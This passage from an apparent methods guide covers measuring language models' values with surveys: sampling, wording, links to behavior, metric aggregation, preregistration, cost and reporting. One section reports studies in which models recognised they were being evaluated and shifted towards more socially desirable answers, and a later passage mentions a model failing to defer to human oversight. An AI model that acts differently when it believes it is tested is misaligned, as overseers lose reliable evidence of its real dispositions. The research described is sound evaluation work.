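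The error in a questionnaire's average score also depends on whether a change affects every answer in the same way. If paraphrasing moves each answer independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors largely cancel, and the average over 143 questions has a standard error of about 0.008. If a friendly tone shifts all the answers together by 0.1, the average is off by 0.1 however many questions the survey has.

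Wording sometimes has only a small effect. On the knowledge test MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and that prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance. A small pilot can show whether extra wordings are worth the effort.

With 100 calls per question, a reasonable plan is to write ten paraphrases and sample each one ten times, five with the options in their original order and five in reverse. The paraphrases should keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same, as Messing recommends. Forced choices, scales with a midpoint and free answers are different tasks, so researchers should report their results separately instead of averaging them.

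## Do a model's survey answers predict what it does?

Libovický points out that nothing guarantees a link between a language model's survey answers and its behavior. In his example, a man tells an interviewer that men should do their fair share of the housework, and survey researchers assume that this has some bearing on his life, such as how he votes. A model, however, may endorse a value when asked about it directly and still write texts that go against it. Libovický knew of no method for testing this and left it out of his study. Other researchers have tried several methods, most of them since his paper but at least one before it.

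### Why better survey measurement can't settle it

Suppose two models give identical answers to a questionnaire in every run, and both call family "very important" in 90 of 100 runs. But when a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to care for a sick parent, one usually advises staying and the other leaving. They still have the same MSD, KLD, Wasserstein distance and self-correlation distance, because these metrics use only the survey answers. With a thousand runs, we could estimate the share of "very important" answers more precisely, but we would not learn what advice either model gives.

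More samples help once the researcher has also measured behavior, because random error in either the survey scores or the behavior scores weakens the observed correlation between them. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, and chance accounts for 40% of the variation in the survey scores and 20% of the variation in the behavior scores. The observed correlation is then 0.4 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.28. Sampling more replies would bring it closer to 0.4, but not above it.

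### Rating someone else's actions

Shen and colleagues compared ways of reading a model's answers to 206 World Values Survey questions. They also tested whether those answers fit the model's judgments of concrete actions. For each question, they had GPT-4 Turbo write ten everyday situations, each with two actions that reflect opposite values. In one situation about the importance of family, a person's spouse wants to take in their elderly parents, and the person either prepares a room or suggests a nearby assisted living facility. GPT-4 then checked that each situation was realistic and relevant to the question.

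The models rated how much they favored each action. Shen and colleagues added up the probability a model gave to the survey options at each end of the scale, then correlated these totals with the model's ratings of the matching actions. For example, a model might put 70% of its probability on the "important" end and give a score of 8 to preparing the room.

Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 reached about 0.4 with sampled text, which means that their survey answers accounted for only about 16% of the variation in the ratings. Smaller models and those that followed instructions poorly had no significant correlation or a negative one.

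The test probably explains part of this weakness. Someone who loves their parents may choose assisted living because the care is better there, yet the dataset counts that choice as a sign of valuing family less. Most real decisions involve several values, so one survey answer couldn't fully predict them even for a perfectly consistent respondent. The models also only rated a fictional person's actions rather than acting themselves. Still, if survey answers don't predict well how a model judges specific cases, there is little reason to trust them to predict what it does.

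### From stated values to advice

The experiment in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* is closer to ordinary use, because the models had to write advice. The researchers collected 1,194 scenarios and used GPT-4o to turn them into 4,941 requests for advice that don't name any values. They gave each model three tasks:

- State whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values.
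- Reply to the user immediately.
- Write four steps of reasoning and then reply.

Two versions of GPT-4.1 identified the values in each reply and judged whether the reply encouraged or discouraged them. The table shows how well the replies to a sample of 500 requests matched the stated values, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
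| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

The stated values of all four models predicted their advice better than chance, but only roughly. Reasoning before answering improved the match only for Gemini.

The researchers counted a value that was missing from a reply as neutral, so these scores don't mean that the models contradicted themselves half the time. If a model answers that advice should encourage five values and then writes a short reply about two of them, the other three count as mismatches even though the reply contradicts nothing. On the full set of requests, GPT-4o's immediate replies were 0.1685 from its stated values on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a total of about 3.4 steps across all ten values, where going from "encourage" to neutral is one step.

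The scoring model also made mistakes. Its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was about 0.62, so even a perfectly consistent model would have lost points.

The metric, macro-F1, is another problem because it gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Suppose a model answers that it would encourage benevolence in 95 of 100 cases, stay neutral in four and discourage it in one, but its advice encourages benevolence in all 100. The advice matches the answers 95% of the time, yet the macro-F1 is only 0.32. This may be why GPT-4o scored close to chance on benevolence and self-direction, two values it endorsed often.

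The researchers also compared GPT-4o's reasoning with the reply that followed. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply, while security and universalism were more likely to appear in both. The researchers suggest that training models to give safe and acceptable replies may cause this. The difference isn't necessarily a fault, since a good adviser can consider status and decide that safety matters more. But scoring the reasoning and scoring the reply can produce different value profiles from the same run, so claims about what users receive should be based on the reply.

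### Do models give the answers that look best?

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Models seem to do something similar. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared three models with respondents to the American National Election Studies on nine questions. On average, all three models chose the socially desirable answer more often than people did. The gap was largest for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose answers about refugees, health insurance and gay marriage clustered on the desirable option.

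This doesn't show that the models were hiding other opinions. Their training may have made them favor the desirable answers, and the human respondents may have adjusted their answers to look better.

A model's survey answers may not predict what it does if it answers differently when it recognizes a test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models detected that they were being evaluated and shifted towards more desirable personality profiles. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the models in that study appeared more extraverted and less neurotic. The study measured personality, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is for questions about values.

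Okada and colleagues measured how far models can deliberately inflate their scores. Nine models played 50 invented people with known personalities and rated 60 statements twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. To measure the change in scores between the two, they divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across the invented people. The shifts were consistently large on ordinary rating scales.

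They then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair concerned different traits but were at most 0.18 points apart in desirability on a nine-point scale, so a model couldn't look better just by picking the more flattering one. It could also choose the middle of the answer scale if it preferred neither. Pairing the statements made the shifts much smaller, and the answers still largely matched the invented personalities.

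However, this experiment can't show how much models flatter themselves without being asked. A model that already gave its most flattering answers under the honest instruction would show no shift.

The psychometrics review reports that models avoid mentioning less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but express them when asked indirectly. Ye and colleagues examined lists of words that models had given to describe their own values and found none close in meaning to hedonism, achievement or self-direction. All three values appeared when models gave advice, for instance about enjoying life in a new city. The models may be concealing these values, but a question about moving to a new city also naturally brings up enjoyment.

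### Arguing both sides

Researchers can also test whether a model keeps to one position. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses a language model to turn disputes described on Wikipedia into about 115,000 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A model with a firm view should give compatible answers to both. Another model rates each pair of answers from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the benchmark converts the average to a score from 0 to 100.

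Refusals complicate the score. A pair counts as 50 if the model refuses only one prompt and 100 if it refuses both, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly consistent. A model that condemns sweatshops and declines to defend them has a clear position, but it could get either 50 or 100, depending on whether the judge treats the second answer as a refusal or an opinion.

Because the value of each refusal is fixed, one can remove refusals from the published scores. The last column shows the result.

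| Model | Score | Refused one prompt | Refused both | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 42.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 11.7% | 0.5% | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.5 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o is just as large when refusals are excluded. Claude Sonnet 4 also often replied that it lacked information, including for both prompts in 15% of pairs. Even if all those pairs had scored 100, its score on the remaining pairs would be about 63.

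The scale is also narrower in practice than it looks. When Gupta and colleagues gave the judge pairs of answers written to agree, it scored them at 81.5 on average, while human annotators gave a sample of these pairs 99. A score of 68 is therefore fairly close to the highest score a consistent model is likely to get.

A low score is harder to interpret. The prompts ask why "you believe" something, but GPT-4o may treat them as requests to make a case, as a debate coach would. Its score would then reflect a willingness to argue either side, not a lack of values. A high score doesn't mean that a model's values are good, because a model could consistently defend values that many people reject, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

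### Writing and judging by the same principle

Some systems use one model both to write text and to check it. *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a principle the same way in both roles. Each model received 158 principles, on topics such as physical safety, and wrote about 100 short exchanges for each one, roughly half meant to follow the principle and half to violate it. The same model then judged each exchange without seeing the original writing instructions. The score is the share of verdicts that matched those instructions.

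With Chinese prompts, GPT-5.1 scored 99.8%, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 71.0% in its ordinary version and 98.9% in its reasoning version. Wu and colleagues examined 200 mismatches from the benchmark and found that in 82% of them the model had failed to write the requested kind of exchange, usually by producing something acceptable when asked for a violation. Only 15% were reversed judgments about right and wrong. If that share also holds for the ordinary version of Qwen3-Next-80B, which had mismatches in 29% of cases, it reversed its judgment in only about 4% of all cases.

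A model may fail to write a violation because it lacks the skill or because it was trained to avoid producing harmful text. In the second case, it gets a low consistency score for acting in line with a value.

The score can also be too high. Qwen3 14B scored 93.5%, but only 9% of its exchanges were meant to be violations. When Wu and colleagues gave both types of exchange equal weight, its score fell to 67.6%. These figures imply that its verdict matched the instructions for about 99% of the exchanges meant to follow a principle and 36% of those meant to violate one.

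The prompt supplies the principle in both roles, so the test doesn't show which principles a model would choose for itself. It is most useful for deciding whether a model can be trusted to check its own work.

### Evidence that values do carry over

Ye and colleagues found more encouraging results. In the study that produced their five value groups, they also measured 17 models' values from free-form replies to two very different sets of prompts, one of questions designed to bring out values and one of attempts to provoke harmful replies. The correlation between a model's two value profiles averaged 0.87. Models with more consistent profiles also tended to have higher safety scores, with a correlation of 0.73.

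The 0.87 correlation suggests that the values in a model's replies can be fairly stable across tasks. However, each profile has only five values, and most assistants probably have a similar pattern, such as more social responsibility than risk-taking. Profiles from two different models might therefore also be highly correlated. Comparing one model's first profile with another model's second would show how much of the 0.87 is specific to each model.

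The link with safety is much weaker evidence because it depends on the three least consistent models, Mistral 7B v0.1, Vicuna 7B and Qwen 1.5 1.8B, which also had the three lowest safety scores. Among the other 14 models, the correlation is about −0.03. The two measures also overlap, because the harmful prompts and the safety scores come from the same benchmark. A model that complies with those prompts will get a low safety score and express different values in its responses to them than it does in ordinary advice.

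Neither result contradicts the weak correlations that Shen and colleagues found, because Ye and colleagues compared free-form replies with other free-form replies, not with survey answers. If anything, their results suggest that a sample of a model's ordinary writing may predict its other writing better than a questionnaire does.

### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim about the model | What to add to the survey |
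|---|---|
| Its answers resemble those of a population | Nothing, because the claim is only about answers |
| Its answers aren't just flattering | Paired statements that are equally desirable |
| It approves of actions that fit its stated values | Ratings of actions in concrete situations |
| Its advice reflects its stated values | Replies to requests for advice, with human checks on the scoring |
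| It keeps its position when the framing changes | Prompts from opposing sides, with refusals reported separately |
| It applies a principle equally when writing and judging | The two-role test, with a check that it wrote the intended cases |
| It acts on a value when doing a job | The job itself, or a close simulation |

The last claim is the hardest to support, and none of the tests in this section supports it, because the models only rated, advised, argued or judged. An employer who wants to know which values affect a model's hiring decisions should give it realistic applications, as Khan and colleagues did with cover letters, and vary only the detail being tested. A model's description of what it would do is still a stated answer, so if the model can send emails or spend money, the researcher should record which actions it takes in a test environment.

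## How should the results be combined and reported, and what does it cost?

A full evaluation of models' values produces many numbers, but readers usually want to know which model came out best. The researcher can report one average score, a sum of ranks, a separate score for each metric, or a threshold that models must meet on every metric, and this choice can change the answer even when the results are the same.

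### Four ways to combine three metrics

The table uses Libovický's results for English chain-of-thought prompts, sampled replies and American respondents. MSD, KLD and self-correlation distance have different scales, so the table divides each score by the largest distance between any two countries in his study on the same metric (0.069, 0.44 and 0.95, respectively). A score below 1 means the model is closer to Americans than the two most dissimilar countries are to each other.

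| Model | MSD | KLD | Self-correlation distance | Average | Rank sum | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.71 | 0.87 | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.90 | 2.57 | 1.32 | 1.59 | 7 | 1 of 3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 3.34 | 1.36 | 1.85 | 8 | 1 of 3 |
| EuroLLM | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.83 | 1.95 | 10 | 0 of 3 |

Mistral's average of 0.87 appears to put it within the human range, but its self-correlation distance is 1.71 times the limit. Chance may explain part of this, because the human figures come from much larger samples. In the average, good scores on single questions offset a poor score on the correlations between answers. Anyone who used Mistral to estimate how many Americans hold two particular opinions at once would still get those correlations wrong.

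The average also depends on how the metrics are weighted and scaled. Weighting the three metrics equally gives the two marginal ones two-thirds of the total. If marginal and structural agreement count for half each, Mistral's average rises from 0.87 to 1.08, which is outside the human range. With equal weights, taking the square root of MSD and KLD, which both grow roughly with the square of a small difference, raises the average to 1.01.

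Mistral's first place is more secure than its score, because Qwen would overtake it only if self-correlation distance had at least about 77% of the weight. Last place is less secure. Llama 3 falls behind EuroLLM when self-correlation distance has less than 16% of the weight.

A rank sum, which adds up each model's ranks across the metrics, avoids the problem of different scales. The model with the lowest total comes first. But a rank sum ignores the size of the differences. Llama 3 ranks above Qwen on MSD because of a difference of 0.003 in the original scores, which is less than the error that Libovický tolerated with 100 samples. That difference counts as much as the one between Qwen and EuroLLM, which is 21 times as large.

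Adding other set-ups to a ranking can also change which of two set-ups has the better rank sum. Mistral with chain-of-thought prompts beats Mistral with direct prompts on MSD and KLD but loses on self-correlation distance. In a ranking of only these two, the chain-of-thought version wins with a rank sum of 4 to 5 (lower is better). In a ranking of all eight English set-ups with sampling, the direct version wins by 6 to 8. The order reverses because four other set-ups fall between the two on self-correlation distance, while only one does on KLD.

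If one model is worse than another on every metric, no choice of positive weights can rank it higher. Here this is true only of EuroLLM, which does worse than Mistral on all three metrics. Even this result is worth checking for random error, because the two models' self-correlation distances are fairly close (1.74 and 1.62).

A profile reports each metric separately, so it shows trade-offs that an average can hide. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small Llama model with several methods and averaged three measures of how varied the replies were. The averages were similar, but the measure based on similarity of meaning suggested that training on preferences generally reduced variety. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, likewise argues that evaluations of AI agents should report diagnostic results and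 not only an average.

Researchers can report both an overall score and the detailed results behind it. The US standards agency NIST did this in ARIA, a pilot program that combined expert annotations with feedback from human testers. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, evaluators can start from one high-level score and move down a tree to specific behaviors. NIST still planned to explore how to weight the indicators and how to carry uncertainty from the lower levels up to the high-level score.

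Minimum thresholds are useful for decisions, such as whether a model is good enough to simulate a survey. The researcher sets a threshold for each metric, and a good score on one metric can't make up for failing another. None of the four models meets all three thresholds in the table.

The limits need a justification. Since the study compares the models with Americans, the largest difference between Americans and people in another country is arguably a fairer limit than the largest difference between any two countries. For MSD, this lowers the limit from 0.069 to 0.046, and Llama 3 and Qwen no longer meet it. If the limit is the difference between Americans and Britons, every model fails on every metric.

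Random error matters more when a model has to pass several tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 73% chance of passing them all. The researcher should therefore decide in advance whether a model passes when its estimate is below the limit or only when the whole confidence interval is. The second, stricter rule makes sense when wrongly accepting a model would have serious consequences.

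A profile of separate scores is the best default. Thresholds are useful when someone has to accept or reject a model, as long as each one is relevant to the intended use. For instance, an assistant that isn't meant to simulate a population shouldn't have to pass a test of self-correlation distance. If a reader insists on a single score, the researcher can add one to the profile, along with its weights and the range of scores that other reasonable weights would give.

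### Why the choices should come before the results

Using several metrics makes it harder for one flawed metric to mislead people, but it also gives researchers more results to choose from. Libovický's English results contain ten ways to decide which model is closest to Americans. The winners are:

| Prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampled | KLD, greedy | KLD, sampled | Self-correlation distance, sampled |
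|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | EuroLLM | Mistral |
| Chain-of-thought | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |

Each of the four models comes first in at least one comparison, so any of their developers could leave out the other results and truthfully report that their model came first. Libovický reports all the results. His appendix covers three languages and six countries, and contains 720 distances between models and people.

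Selective reporting can be unintentional. A researcher who expects Mistral to do well may look harder for errors if it ranks last than if it ranks first, or decide after seeing the results that sampled KLD is the most meaningful metric.

Statistical tests have a similar problem. If there are no real differences, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Metrics calculated from the same replies aren't independent, so the actual chance is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

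The simplest remedy is to name one main metric and one main comparison before collecting the data. If several comparisons are equally important, the researcher can use Holm's correction, which sorts their *m* p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails.

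Writing down the plan in advance is called preregistration. It is recommended in *Best Practice*, a guide to automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, published in July 2026, as the Network's first such guidance. The Network recommends reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before work with the model begins. For a value evaluation, the draft can include the final tables with empty cells, which makes it obvious if a metric is later dropped.

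The plan should fix the population, the metrics, any weights or limits, the comparisons, and how to treat refusals. Researchers can still follow up on surprises, as long as they label those analyses as exploratory.

If finding a good prompt is part of the project, the researcher should choose it on different questions from those used for the final score. The Network suggests, as a rough starting point, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. In a 143-question survey, that leaves 29 to 43 questions for the final score. If the score is meant to generalize to all similar questions, its standard error would be about twice as large as with all 143. This is a good reason not to tune the prompt unless the project requires it.

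### What official guidance leaves out

NIST also released an initial draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated evaluations, on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that it recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test measured.

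Most of this advice also applies to value evaluations, but both guides focus on capabilities, such as answering graduate-level science questions. NIST's draft does so explicitly, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), although it adds that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Smith reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks less effective for subjective evaluations.

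The Network doesn't cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, or the interpretation of results. Value evaluations largely measure propensity, and interpreting their results is often the hardest part. The Network suggests comparing models with people where appropriate, but gives no advice on which people to choose when populations disagree.

Some advice for evaluating capabilities would spoil an evaluation of values. The Network allows evaluators to adjust the prompt over successive runs, for example to reduce refusals, in order to find out the most that a model can do. This is reasonable for mathematics, where a better prompt can reveal a hidden skill, but there is no best performance on a question about religion. A researcher who rewrites the prompt until the model stops refusing, or until it agrees with Americans, is selecting the answer.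 Refusals are part of the result, and every model should get the same prompts unless there is a technical reason to change them.

The guides' standards for repetition are also too loose for a value evaluation. The Network recommends several trials per question, balanced against the budget. The researchers at Princeton University object that NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs and reworded prompts to be a basic requirement, and they recommend separate scores for properties such as consistency and robustness. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

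Five runs can show that an agent succeeds only some of the time, but they are too few to estimate an answer distribution. The Princeton proposal is still useful for measuring values because it separates variation between statements from variation between runs, which an average combines. One model might always agree with half the statements in a survey and always disagree with the rest, while another agrees with each statement in half of its runs. Both agree 50% of the time, but only the first gives users predictable answers.

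Another response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks NIST to recognize behavioral safety as a separate objective. Its examples include a model that fails to defer to human oversight when a user is in crisis. Testing for such failures comes closer to measuring values than a capability benchmark does, although a model can behave safely without sharing anyone's values. NIST's next draft on evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, concerns how far AI improves what people can do and doesn't appear to cover behavioral safety.

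### A protocol for value evaluations

The steps below combine this general guidance with the evidence specific to values. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's English answers are closer to those of Americans or Iranians.

1. Define the claim. "The model has Western values" is too vague to test. "Its answers to these 143 questions, asked in English, have a lower average Wasserstein distance from Americans' answers than from Iranians'" names the questions, language, metric and populations. The researcher also writes down which result would count against the claim, such as a confidence interval for the difference that includes zero.

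2. Run a pilot. About 30 runs with each type of prompt show how much the replies vary and how many are unusable. The researcher reads some of them to check that the software extracts the right number and that the model hasn't reversed the scale. Correcting a misleading instruction is fine at this stage, but changing one because the answers are unwelcome is not.

3. Choose the number of replies. The pilot shows how many the most demanding of the planned metrics needs.

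4. Run direct and reasoned versions. It is best to alternate between them, because a provider may change how it runs a model during the study. If all the direct replies come from Monday and all the reasoned ones from Friday, such a change could look like an effect of reasoning.

5. Vary the wording. Four versions with the same meaning are a manageable minimum, two of them with the options in reverse order. The software must convert answers on the reversed scale back before calculating anything.

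6. Compute the metrics with intervals and human baselines. The intervals should reflect variation between replies and wordings, and also between questions if the claim extends beyond these 143. Useful baselines include two random halves of the American sample, the closest other country and the most distant one.

7. Add a behavioral test if the claim goes beyond survey answers. When another model scores the replies, people should score a representative sample too, as the Network recommends for automated grading in general.

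Self-correlation distance, a structural metric, requires the model to answer all the questions in one conversation, whereas the other metrics work better with a fresh conversation for each question. A researcher who needs both kinds of metric should collect two sets of replies. The choice between one conversation and separate ones also has a large effect on the cost.

### What it costs

With Libovický's 143 questions, 100 samples, two types of prompt and four wordings, the full design requires:

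143 × 100 × 2 × 4 = 114,400 answers

This is more than five times as many answers as Wedgwood and colleagues collected from four models. But the number of answers is a poor guide to the price, because providers usually charge by the token and conversations vary greatly in length.

The estimates below assume a prompt of 60 tokens, a direct reply of 5 tokens and a reasoned reply of 200. They also assume a price of $1 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $5 per million output tokens (the text it writes). Real prices vary, but this affects the total costs more than the comparison between designs.

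| Design | Answers | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation for each question | 114,400 | 6.9 million | 11.7 million | $65 |
| One conversation per run, justifications kept | 114,400 | 1,327 million | 11.7 million | $1,385 |
| One conversation per run, only numbers kept | 114,400 | 535 million | 11.7 million | $593 |
| Reduced version, fresh conversations | 5,720 | 0.3 million | 0.6 million | $3 |

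With fresh conversations, reasoned answers account for about $61 of the $65 total. If the reasoning averaged 2,639 tokens, as Qwen3.5's did in Madur's study, the total would rise to about $760.

Putting the whole questionnaire in one conversation costs 21 times as much because the model receives all the earlier text again with every question. For *Q* questions, with *p* tokens per prompt and *r* per reply, the input for one run is:

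input = *p* × *Q*(*Q* + 1)/2 + *r* × *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2

The input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of questions. By the last question, a conversation with justifications contains about 37,000 tokens, which is more than some small models can accept. Deleting the justifications and keeping the numbers cuts the cost by more than half, but it changes the text the model is given before it answers. Some providers charge less for text they have already processed. If they charged a tenth of the normal price for that text, the $1,385 design would cost about $200.

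People's time can easily cost more than the tokens. Writing three new versions of each of the 143 questions produces 429 rewrites. At three minutes each, including a check that the meaning hasn't changed, this takes about 21 hours. Varying only the instructions that all the questions share takes far less time, but then the study can't show how sensitive the answers are to the wording of the questions themselves.

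The full design may also be larger than necessary. It collects 100 replies for each of four wordings, or 400 per question for each type of prompt. A researcher who needs only 100 per question for each type of prompt can collect 25 with each wording, which takes 28,600 replies in total and costs about $16.

The reduced version in the table keeps all 143 questions, both types of prompt and all four wordings, but draws only five replies for each combination. This gives 20 replies per question with each type of prompt. Drawing fewer replies is a better way to save money than dropping wordings.

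With the reduced version's 20 replies, the margin of error for a single answer's share is up to 22 percentage points, and KLD is about 0.23 too high on a question where the model uses all ten options. That excess is more than half the largest distance between countries. The reduced version is therefore suitable for average scores, with MSD corrected for the small sample, but not for KLD, the diversity of answers to a single question, or self-correlation distance.

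A researcher on a small budget who needs a structural metric can choose 20 questions in advance and ask them in one conversation. With direct prompts, 100 such runs cost about $1.40, and each run needs about a fiftieth of the input of the full questionnaire. Twenty questions still produce 190 pairs of questions, enough to examine a topic such as how views on religion relate to views on the family.

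If the budget covers only one type of prompt, the researcher should use the one closest to how people use the system. Even a small behavioral test is better than none. Fifty requests for advice, answered ten times each, would add 500 replies, and the main expense would be having people check the scoring.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat the evaluation and see which choices affected the result. The Network recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. A value evaluation needs some further details. The report should include:

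- the claim, the human population, the survey wave and weights, and any departures from the original plan
- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs, as well as any compression of an open-weight model's parameters
- every prompt in every language, the order of the questions and options, and whether each question had a fresh conversation
- the decoding method, temperature, nucleus limit, reasoning setting and average number of reasoning tokens
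- the number of replies per question for each wording and type of prompt
- the number of refusals, neutral answers and unreadable answers, and how the analysis treated them
- the formula for each metric, including the direction of KLD and the treatment of zeros and undefined correlations
- the results for each type of prompt and each wording, with intervals and human baselines
- any replies in which the model mentioned that it might be taking a test

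Reports should state the number of runs as well as the temperature, even when the temperature was zero. The Network points out that replies can still vary at that setting, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

Refusals and unreadable answers need separate counts because a refusal may reflect a policy of not taking sides, while an unreadable answer may only mean that the software failed to recognize "rather important" as an option. The Network suggests finding refusals at scale by searching for common refusal phrases or using another model. People should check a sample of any labels a model produces.

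A simple calculation shows how much missing answers could matter. If a share *u* of the replies is usable and their average is *a* on a scale from 0 to 1, the average with all the missing answers filled in must lie between:

*u* × *a* and *u* × *a* + (1 − *u*)

In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave usable answers in 96.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 79.0%. If the usable answers of both models averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average over all cases could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.42 for GPT-5.4, but from 0.32 to 0.53 for Gemini. The limits of each range assume that every missing answer falls at the same end of the scale. These ranges are most useful for unreadable answers, where the model did choose an option. After a refusal there may be no answer to recover, so the refusal rate should be reported as a separate result.

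Summary scores should be published with the results for each question. According to researchers at Princeton University, NIST's draft advises evaluators to consider publishing both, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. For value evaluations, individual replies are especially useful if each is labelled with the run, wording and type of prompt that produced it. Other researchers can then choose a different metric, population or set of weights without paying for new answers.
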